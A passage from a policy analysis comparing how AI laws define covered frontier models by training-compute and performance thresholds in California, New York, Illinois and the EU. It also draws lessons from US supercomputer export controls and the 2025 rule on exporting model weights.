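Earlier versions of SB 53 gave the state's Attorney General more power. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the July 2025 text let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. But he could not add poorer developers, or those well behind the frontier, unless legislators passed another law. If he concluded that such developers might create a substantial catastrophic risk, he had to send the Legislature a proposal promptly.

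Legislators later replaced even that power with an annual report in which the Department of Technology only recommends changes, according to a California Assembly analysis. According to the enacted law's findings, models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future, and the state may then need more legislation. But the law no longer singles out this risk as a reason for an official to propose changes.

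The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and its instructions point towards a higher threshold. It must consider how to limit the term "frontier model" to models at the frontier, which advances as leading developers use more compute and better methods. It must also favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A compute-equivalence clause does poorly on all of these criteria. If the department follows its instructions, a model that matches the frontier of 2024 at a hundredth of the cost will fall further outside the law's scope each year.

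### New York's distillation clause

New York came closest to keeping a form of compute equivalence. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of those, if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. The act defined distillation as using a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

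This definition's performance test was much narrower than SB 1047's, because it compared a small model only with the model it was distilled from. The clause did not cover a developer who matched a frontier model independently, or one whose distilled model was clearly weaker than its teacher. The standard of comparison also changed over time, because every new model above the threshold could serve as a teacher.

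The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) pointed out that the act paired this clause with a high cost threshold. Its duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's flagship model would have made a frontier model under the act but owed no duties for it. The clause therefore mainly concerned leading companies that shrink their own models into cheaper versions.

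Even those companies could have done a lot of training for less than $5 million. At the example's 2024 price, that amount buys 5 × 10^24 operations, more than DeepSeek used for R1 and about nine times what OpenAI used for gpt-oss-20b. Only the cost of the final training run counted toward the threshold, which left out failed experiments and the teacher's own training. The cost floor protected small developers, but since $5 million buys a better model every year, it would also have weakened the clause by exempting increasingly capable distilled models.

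Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing changes with the Legislature that brought it closer to California's law, as Gluck (2026) explained in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) then replaced the act's main provisions. The new provisions define a frontier model in the same words as California's law, count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the same way, and drop the distillation clause.

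Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, and the new rules start on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that the amendment replaced the compute test for large developers with a revenue test. From 2028, a state office must publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the law. The office can also write rules to implement the law, but the amendment gives it no express power to change the 10^26 threshold.

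Michigan's House Bill 4668 used spending thresholds instead of an operation count. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes the bill as covering any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. Unlike a threshold of 10^26 operations, a rule like this would cover a big company that trains only cheap models, but it would not cover a small company that matches one of those models for $1 million.

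### Illinois and the common template

Reason Foundation warned that developers would face an increasingly complicated patchwork of rules if five or ten more states wrote their own definitions. Illinois, the third state to pass a frontier AI law, instead closely followed the definitions and thresholds of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law's main addition is a compulsory independent audit. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it, as SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

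The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, also counts later training towards the 10^26 total and sets the revenue threshold for large developers at $500 million. It requires a yearly report from 2029, which may recommend changes to the act, but it doesn't require a specific review of what counts as a frontier model. Of the three laws, only California's requires officials to reconsider that definition.

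| Law or bill | Which models | Money condition | Fine-tuning | Distilled models | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed, vetoed | Above 10^26 operations | Compute for the model above $100 million | New covered model from 3 × 10^25 operations, if above $10 million | No rule | Agency updates compute figures yearly from 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Fuller duties above $500 million of revenue | Added to the total | No rule | Yearly recommendations on the definitions from 2027 |
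| New York's RAISE Act, original text | Above 10^26 operations, or distilled from such a model | Compute above $100 million, or $5 million if distilled; developer's total above $100 million | No separate rule | Covered above $5 million | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, amended | Above 10^26 operations | Fuller duties above $500 million of revenue | Added to the total | No rule | Yearly report from 2028 may recommend changes |
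| Illinois's SB 315, Senate version | Above 10^26 operations | Fuller duties above $500 million of revenue | Added to the total | No rule | Yearly report from 2029 may recommend changes |

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes it as a proposal to turn the three states' approach into federal law, with some additions. A federal definition would also influence California, because SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with that definition as far as the state law's purposes allow.

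A recent federal executive order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models without specifying an amount of compute, and left that decision to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The director could lower the threshold as training became more efficient, or raise it as leading models grew. Developers would have less warning of either change than if the threshold were set by statute.

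### More models above a fixed line

Raw compute thresholds also cover more models over time, but they do so because developers buy more compute and their new models exceed the fixed threshold. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which implies that the number will nearly double each year between those years.

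Spending and hardware prices drive this growth. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler reported, a developer that starts at 10^25 operations passes 10^26 in about 20 months. If compute prices kept falling as in the four-year example, 10^26 operations would cost about $21 million at the end of 2030, which many more companies could pay.

As more models pass a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, the newly covered models are not weaker than earlier ones, because better methods keep raising what that much compute can produce. But a model that barely passes the threshold in 2030 may be far behind that year's leading models, so a fixed threshold gradually covers developers that are not at the frontier.

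A raw threshold reaches small developers much later than a compute-equivalence clause with a frozen reference. With h = 1.3, the price of 10^26 operations would take about 35 years to fall from $100 million to $10,000. A hobbyist could therefore not afford to cross a raw threshold until around 2060, but could afford to match the 2024 reference model by late 2031. SB 1047's final text would never have covered hobbyists, because it applied only to developers who used more than $100 million worth of compute to train a model, or more than $10 million worth to fine-tune a covered one.

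Growth in the number of covered models could affect companies in between much sooner. If 200 models exceed 10^26 operations in 2030, some of their developers may have little revenue and own models that pose no unusual risk. The three state laws limit the burden on such developers by reserving their heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. California could also raise the compute threshold, and its legislators said in SB 53 that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A higher threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable, but it would also exempt models more capable than any that existed when the Legislature chose 10^26.

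## The European Union's power to designate models of equivalent capability

The European Union's AI Act also starts with a raw compute threshold, presuming that a general-purpose AI model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, can give a smaller model the same legal status if it decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Unlike SB 1047's performance test, this power does not apply automatically, so the developer of an efficient small model normally has no extra duties until officials have examined that model and issued a decision.

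### Article 51

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model legally has systemic risk if (a) it has "high impact capabilities" or (b) the Commission has decided that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in point (a). The compute threshold serves as evidence for point (a), since a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities unless its provider (roughly, the person or organisation that develops it and puts it on the market) can show otherwise.

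The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Read literally, point (a) requires neither a set amount of training compute nor a Commission decision. A model trained with 10^24 operations would meet it immediately if it matched the best in the world. Point (a) therefore resembles an automatic compute-equivalence clause whose reference point changes as the most advanced models improve.

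The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) make this possibility mostly theoretical. Until the Commission adopts further rules, a provider must notify it only if the model's compute passes 10^25 operations or if the provider makes a very large modification to somebody else's model that already has high-impact capabilities. Other providers don't have to report how their models compare with the leading models. The Commission would therefore usually need point (b) to cover an efficient small model.

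### Starting, contesting and ending a designation

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission may designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Article 90 lets the panel send such an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. National governments and competitors can complain, but Article 52 gives them no formal role in starting a designation and sets no deadline for one. The Commission "may" designate a model, so it could designate one small model but not another that is equally capable.

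Officials must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*. These are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and other evidence of capability, the model's reach among businesses, and the number of registered end users. The annex doesn't weight the criteria or set a minimum score. An efficient model will usually look harmless on two of them, parameters and compute, so a designation based on capability would have to rest mainly on the benchmarks.

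The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, however capable it is. The European Commission explained in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through reach, scalability or scaffolding (software that helps a model use tools and work in several steps). A designation based on reach alone might still be open to challenge, because the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities.

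The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months. It must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again. The provider could also challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue earlier, when it notifies the Commission, that the model isn't among the most advanced or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Safeguards don't help its case, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage systemic risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent.

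### What changes for the provider

According to the European Commission's page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, all providers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The guidelines add model evaluations and cybersecurity to these extra duties. If the Commission designates a model under point (b), the extra duties begin when it informs the provider.

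Providers of open-weight models also lose two exemptions once the model has systemic risk. If the licence is free and open-source and they don't charge for access, they normally don't have to prepare the technical documentation or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there.

People who modify a designated model usually don't take on these duties. The guidelines treat them as providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Anyone who passes that limit becomes the provider of another model with systemic risk, and the Commission doesn't need to designate it separately.

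The guidelines are less clear about distillation. They treat everything a provider does to a model after its main pretraining run as part of that model's lifecycle, and they mention distillation as one technique that makes models hard to tell apart. A smaller model that a provider distills from its own covered model may therefore count as the same model. This reasoning does not apply when another company trains a new small model on the covered model's outputs, so the Commission would probably need to designate the new model for it to be covered.

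### Equivalent to what?

How the designation power's effect changes over time depends on which models the Commission compares a small model with. The articles suggest the most advanced models, because point (b) refers back to point (a) and the definition of high-impact capabilities mentions the most advanced models. But the Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, describes the power as covering models equivalent to "those captured by the set threshold".

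The preamble's phrase could mean either the capabilities that training with 10^25 operations produced in 2023, when legislators agreed on the number, or those that it produces now. The table shows the compute required under each interpretation, assuming that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year and that the leading model's compute starts at 10^25 operations and grows fourfold a year.

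| End of year | To match 10^25 operations of 2023 | To match 10^25 operations with current methods | To match the leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| 2025 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| 2027 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^27 |
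| 2028 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^28 |

If the Commission compared models with the fixed capability level of 2023, it would be able to designate more small models every year. If it compares them with the leading model, it can designate a small model on capability only when the developer has found a way to reach the frontier with much less compute, perhaps by distillation. DeepSeek-R1 did this in early 2025, when it matched Grok 3 with about a third of 10^25 operations. But the duties on designated models took effect only that August, the same month OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-5.

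The Commission defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. In its guidelines, it says it expects the level for such capabilities to change over time and does not consider it "a fixed level of capabilities". The people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for these models made the same assumption. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they said they had expected only about 5 to 15 providers to have systemic-risk duties, because the definition concerns capabilities at the level of the most advanced models.

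The frontier interpretation is stronger because, in EU law, a recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. There is also a decent argument for a fixed level. A model equivalent to the most advanced ones already meets point (a), so point (b) would add little for capabilities if it used the same standard. It would still have some use, because it also covers impact and lets the Commission decide the status of a model that nobody had to report.

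That interpretation also helps some providers above the threshold. By the end of 2026, a model trained with slightly more than 10^25 operations will probably be far behind the most capable models, and its provider can use this to contest the presumption. Under the guidelines, officials will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. As with the American thresholds, more models will exceed the threshold each year, but many of their providers may have a good case for being released from the duties.

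### The power to change the threshold and add benchmarks

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, when developments such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make this necessary to reflect the state of the art. It doesn't specify whether the threshold should go up or down. Better algorithms could justify lowering it if the aim is to keep covering a given capability, or raising it if the aim is to cover only the frontier.

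The Commission would make such changes through delegated acts, which are rules it can adopt without a new law. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can block a delegated act within three months, and either can extend that period by three more months. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects. Article 52 gives the Commission a similar power over the criteria in Annex XIII.

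This power could turn the EU's case-by-case system into an automatic one. The guidelines list a few events that oblige a provider to notify the Commission, but that list applies only while no delegated act has changed the thresholds or indicators. If the Commission added a benchmark score that created a presumption of high-impact capabilities, every provider whose model reached that score would have to notify, even if training took only 10^24 operations. If the score were permanent, the rule would in effect be a compute-equivalence clause with a frozen reference.

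The Commission has received a proposal for such a test. In October 2025, its in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), released six studies by outside experts on how to classify general-purpose models. One of them, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), would combine scores on several benchmarks into one number. According to its abstract in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, the benchmarks could include MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, a set of hard mathematics problems and the programming test HumanEval. The weight of each score would come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores on which models differ most. A model would have high-impact capabilities if its combined score passed a threshold based on a reference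 model.

Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice of reference model to the enforcement authority because it involves law, policy and judgements about risk. They recommend updating the method every six months. An update that replaced only the benchmarks that had become too easy would leave the standard for comparison fixed, but one that also replaced the reference model would change it. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

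Another study in the collection, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, deals with widely used models that may be far from the frontier. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, and gives biased outputs as an example of a risk that grows with use. A rule based on reach would cover a popular small model regardless of its training compute, but would leave out a more capable model with few users.

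### The position in late 2026

The threshold was still 10^25 operations in the version of the Act in force from 27 July 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), had just amended many other parts of the Act but left Articles 51 to 55 and Annex XIII unchanged. It restated the Commission's power to amend the threshold but did not set a new one.

No designation of a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations appears to have been confirmed by early December. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Such a list would show whether any smaller model has been designated, but none seems to be public yet.

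The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate them, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises the rules, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

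The Commission unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That may be enough for the 5 to 15 providers the code's drafters had in mind, but it would be far too few to examine every small model that matches the level of 2023. Staffing would therefore limit how many models the Commission designated, even if a court chose the fixed interpretation.

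### A 10^24-operation open-weight model

Suppose that a start-up in Lyon publishes an open-weight language model in December 2026. The start-up trained it with 10^24 operations, and it performs as well as a good model trained with 10^25 operations in 2023. At the prices in the four-year example, the training run cost about $590,000. Such a model would not be unusual, since Microsoft's Phi-4 reached roughly this combination of compute and performance in December 2024.

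The start-up's model is almost certainly general-purpose. The guidelines treat 10^23 operations of training compute and the ability to generate language as an indication that a model is general-purpose, and the start-up used ten times that much compute. If the licence qualifies as open-source, the start-up needs only a copyright policy and a summary of its training content. It doesn't have to notify the Commission, because it used only a tenth of the compute that creates the presumption of systemic risk.

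Whether the Commission could designate the model for its capabilities depends on the standard of comparison. The model exactly matches the fixed 2023 level, so it would qualify by that standard. But training with 10^25 operations and current methods would produce a much better model, and the leading models of late 2026 are better still. Under the Commission's interpretation, the start-up should therefore not face designation based on capability.

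The start-up could still have a problem if its model became popular. A hosted service with 10,000 registered business customers in the EU would trigger the presumption about reach. Business users are harder to count when the model can be downloaded, because they can copy the parameters without registering with the start-up, and other companies can offer the model to their own customers.

If the Commission designated the model, the start-up would have to evaluate it, manage its risks and write the technical documentation it had been allowed to skip. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, so the start-up could be fined more than twenty times the cost of the training run. Another developer who used more than about 3.3 × 10^23 operations to modify the model would also take on systemic-risk duties, but ordinary fine-tuning uses far less.

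The decision would also come late. Since the start-up had no duty to notify officials, they would probably not learn about the model until anyone could download it. They could then restrict its distribution in the EU but could not recall copies already downloaded. SB 1047's duties, by contrast, would have started before training.

A hobbyist who published an identical model might have no duties. The Act's definition of a provider includes individuals who give models away, but it covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". The guidelines count a first upload to a public repository as placing a model on the market, but they don't explain when an unpaid upload is commercial.

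## US export controls on computers from the 1990s to 2006

No AI law has kept a fixed performance standard in force long enough to show how its coverage changes over time, but the United States has tried something similar with computers. In the 1990s it began to require licences to export any computer above a stated speed to many countries, regardless of price or design. Computers kept getting faster and cheaper, so each threshold soon covered machines that its drafters had not been concerned about. Officials raised the threshold repeatedly, from 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1992 to 190,000 million in 2002. For a few months between those years, the rules applied to an Apple desktop.

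### The measure and the country tiers

The thresholds were set in composite theoretical performance, a measure of speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), whereas training compute is a total number of operations. CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated their Cold War export controls, adopted the measure in 1990. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study for the US government, explain that the formula depends mainly on how fast a computer's processors execute instructions and on the length of the numbers they handle. The formula ignores software, so officials could calculate a rating from the hardware alone, but two computers with the same rating could differ greatly in how well they performed a particular task.

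In 1991 the United States and Japan, then the main suppliers of supercomputers, agreed on special safeguards for computers of 195 MTOPS or more. The Commerce Department raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994). In January 1996 the Clinton administration divided countries into four tiers, which McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) describe in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress.

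| Tier | Examples | When exporters needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada | Never |
| 2 | South America, South Korea, Poland | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers, above 7,000 for everyone |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba | Exports practically banned at any speed |

The change greatly reduced licensing. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reported in *Export Controls* (1998) that the number of computer export licences issued fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

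### The controllability test

Goodman and colleagues had supplied much of the reasoning behind the 1996 thresholds. They argued that a threshold should lie above the speed of computers whose spread nobody can practically prevent. It should also lie below the speed that important military uses require, since computers under the threshold can be exported freely. If U is the speed of the fastest uncontrollable computer and A is the lowest speed needed by any military use that the government can still protect, a useful threshold T satisfies

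U ≤ T < A

If U exceeds the needs of every important use, no threshold works.

Whether a government can control a computer depends on its size and price, how many are in use, whether dealers sell it, and whether customers can add processors without the maker's help. A company can keep track of a dozen machines but not tens of thousands. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a widely sold model becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first ships, when buyers start to resell it. On that basis, they put the performance of the most powerful uncontrollable computers at 4,000 to 5,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade.

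To estimate A, they asked people who ran military computing projects for the least powerful computer that could do each job. One group of research and development uses needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS. Another group, which included military weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, needed at least about 10,000. In 1995 a threshold between roughly 5,000 and 7,000 therefore satisfied both conditions, and the administration chose the top of that range for civilian buyers in tier 3.

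This range could narrow from both sides. Improvements in ordinary computers raise U, and better algorithms reduce the computing that a given military task requires, as they do in AI. Some important tasks had never needed much computing. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at only 958 MTOPS. New tasks that needed more computing could keep the range open, but Goodman and colleagues weren't sure that these would justify controls as strongly as the nuclear and code-breaking work of the Cold War had. They recommended recalculating both limits at least once a year.

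An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing them, which would have let them change over time. The Stanford researchers' 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found the controls still viable but much weaker. It had become harder to find uses that were extremely important, that countries of concern were likely to pursue, and that required more than the computers whose export could not be controlled.

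### The 1997 defence act

Congress, meanwhile, wanted tighter controls. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) recounts that companies had exported several computers without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user. In a defence act that President Clinton signed on 18 November 1997, Congress required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country.

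The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* reproduces the relevant provisions. The Commerce Department had 24 hours to pass a notice on to four other agencies. If any of the five objected within ten days of the notice, the exporter needed a licence; otherwise, it could ship the computer. The department also had to check on every such computer after delivery.

The President could raise the notice level, but the new level took effect only 180 days after he sent Congress a report justifying it. The report had to cover whether other countries sold comparable computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. The administration had argued for a wait of 30 to 60 days. William Reinsch, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, predicted that the provision's "absurdity" would soon become obvious. The provision affected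 few sales at first, since by his estimate American companies were exporting only about two such computers a week.

The 180-day wait applied to the notice level, which was separate from the licence threshold. In August 2000, for example, the President raised the licence threshold with immediate effect, according to GAO. When the notice level lagged behind, exporters still had to report computers they could sell without a licence. Congress later shortened the wait to 60 days. According to a Commerce Department notice, *High Performance Computer Export*, President Clinton sent a report on 19 January 2001, and the new notice level took effect 60 days later, on 20 March.

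### From 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS

The table lists the licence thresholds for civilian buyers in tier 3. In 2000 the government stopped setting a lower threshold for military buyers.

| Announced | Licence threshold (MTOPS) | Multiple of the 1996 level |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 1 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 2.9 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 12 |
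| January 2002 | 190,000 | 27 |

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), which put the 28,000 MTOPS threshold into the regulations, cited continuing technological progress as the reason. The threshold had stayed the same for three and a half years and then rose 27-fold in two and a half. From 195 MTOPS in 1992, it nearly doubled every year on average. If it had stayed at 7,000, it would have covered many ordinary computers by 2004, when most new desktops ranged from 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

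In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, adopted a new measure, adjusted peak performance, which counts the additions and multiplications a computer can do on numbers of 64 bits or more, in weighted trillions per second. The United States adopted it in April 2006 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). GAO reported that the President told Congress the new formula would better distinguish special-order machines from computers that anyone could buy. Even if it did so at first, computers that anyone could buy would eventually reach any fixed speed threshold, whatever the unit.

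### The Power Mac G4

Apple launched the Power Mac G4 on 31 August 1999. According to TechJunkie, the 450 MHz version was rated at 2,775 MTOPS, above the notice level of 2,000. Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* quotes Steve Jobs announcing that the government classified the computer as a supercomputer and prohibited Apple from exporting it to more than 50 countries. Apple's television advertisement showed the machine surrounded by tanks. In it, Apple claimed that the government had classified a personal computer "as a weapon" for the first time, according to the Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*.

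The legal restrictions were much milder. Apple needed no licence to sell the G4 in tiers 1 and 2. In tier 3, which presumably accounts for most of Jobs's 50 countries, it could sell to a civilian buyer if it gave notice and no agency objected within ten days. The 1996 rules required a licence for military buyers there. Tier 4 countries could buy almost no American computers. The government regulated the G4 as a dual-use product, one with both civilian and military uses, not as a weapon.

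When Apple launched the G4, the notice requirement that covered it was already due to end. Clinton had told Congress on 26 July, 36 days before the launch, that he would raise the notice level to 6,500 MTOPS. The act required a 180-day wait, so the old level applied until early 2000. With a 30-day wait, the new level would have taken effect before Apple announced the computer, and with a 60-day wait, the old level would have applied to the G4 for less than four weeks. The G4 was covered because the law was slow to change, and nobody had concluded that the computer was dangerous. Later accounts, including Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban*, often repeat Apple's version.

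The duty to check computers after delivery could have caused more lasting trouble, because the original act required the Commerce Department to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS in tier 3 even after the President raised the notice level. Officials could perhaps check two computers a week, but not every unit of a popular desktop. In October 1999 Congress agreed that a higher notice level would also apply to the checks. Even so, the department had a backlog of about 700 checks in January 2002, some of them for computers that were no longer advanced enough to be controlled.

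### GAO's objections

GAO thought officials had been too quick to declare computers uncontrollable. Its 1998 report criticized Goodman and colleagues for having no empirical evidence for their conclusion. They had not calculated what control would cost, and their estimates of how many machines were too many to track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. The government had also asked them to assess what countries of concern could do with the computers, but the study's principal author said the data were too poor to do so.

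GAO's own review found that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market, and Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom had their own export controls. If these controls worked, U was lower than the Stanford study had estimated, and the 7,000 MTOPS threshold released computers that governments could still have withheld. Their release mattered for some weapons programmes. A 1998 Energy Department study cited by GAO found that faster computers could help China's nuclear programme most, especially if a treaty banned testing. India and Pakistan might benefit even from machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, because their nuclear tests in May 1998 had given them new data.

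GAO was right about the weak evidence, but foreign supply is only part of the controllability argument. If thousands of American computers pass through dealers and second-hand markets, a determined buyer may get one even when no foreign company makes anything similar. A buyer could also purchase a small system and add processors later. GAO asked government agencies whether countries of concern had illegally upgraded American computers this way, and the agencies provided no evidence of it.

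GAO also criticized the later increases. Its 2000 testimony, *Export Controls*, pointed out that neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", the terms officials used to justify the July 1999 increase. The 2002 increase depended on a forecast that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would soon be common. When GAO surveyed ten companies, only Unisys had such a server, IT World Canada reported. GAO called the decision to raise the threshold "analytically weak". *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the case for the new threshold did not fully meet the 1997 act's requirements.

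By 2002 the threshold had reached 190,000 MTOPS, which was also above the minimum needed for every military use in a list that McLoughlin and Fergusson compiled from the two Stanford studies. Simulations of nuclear blasts started at about 10,500 MTOPS, and the most demanding use, signal processing for submarine-detecting sensors towed behind ships, started at about 120,000. The government could have defended the threshold by showing that U had risen as far, but GAO found its evidence inadequate.

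McLoughlin and Fergusson report that in December 2000 GAO called the control system ineffective and joined a Pentagon advisory board and a Washington think tank in recommending that the government abandon MTOPS. One reason was that buyers could link many small computers, each below the threshold, into a powerful system. By January 2001 Clinton also favoured ending the controls, but he kept them because the 1997 act required them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives rejected a repeal of the act's computer provisions by 217 votes to 207.

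### The comparison with AI models

An MTOPS threshold covers any computer that performs well enough, however cheap, so it is more like a compute-equivalence clause with a frozen reference than a raw compute threshold. The computer controls suggest that such a rule can come to cover mass-market products within a few years. Officials must then raise the threshold or handle a growing number of ordinary cases, and a waiting period makes them likely to act late. SB 1047's frozen standard would have had the same problem, although its exemption for harmless models might have reduced it.

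The analogy is weaker for enforcement. Computers are physical objects, so manufacturers could count them and record who bought them. Officials could also visit the buyers, although a visit could confirm only where a computer was, not how its owner used it. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, so it becomes uncontrollable on release, rather than after the two years that Goodman and colleagues allowed for a computer. Export controls on model weights can therefore restrict only those that developers have kept private.

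Export controls also differ from AI laws in purpose. Governments require export licences to keep a technology from particular foreign buyers, so the requirement achieves little once those buyers can get an equivalent elsewhere. SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act mainly require developers to test their models and manage the risks, which could still prevent some harm after similar models become common. Computer exporters could also calculate in advance whether a rule applied to them, but AI developers cannot do this under a performance test.

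## The 2025 US export rule on model weights and its exception for openly available capability

Officials had to keep raising the thresholds in the computer controls by hand, and often did so late. The first US export control for AI models, written in January 2025, included a built-in upward adjustment. Developers needed a licence to export the weights (parameters) of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, but the rule exempted those that fell below the level of the best model anyone could download. As a capability spreads, a compute-equivalence clause with a frozen reference covers more models, whereas this exception was meant to release them.

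### What the rule controlled

The control was one entry in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before it left office. Most of the rule concerned AI chips. The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of any AI model "trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'", counting those used in fine-tuning. The bureau would normally refuse a licence unless the weights were going to one of 18 listed partners, among them the United Kingdom, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based in those places could usually receive weights without a licence, subject to security conditions.

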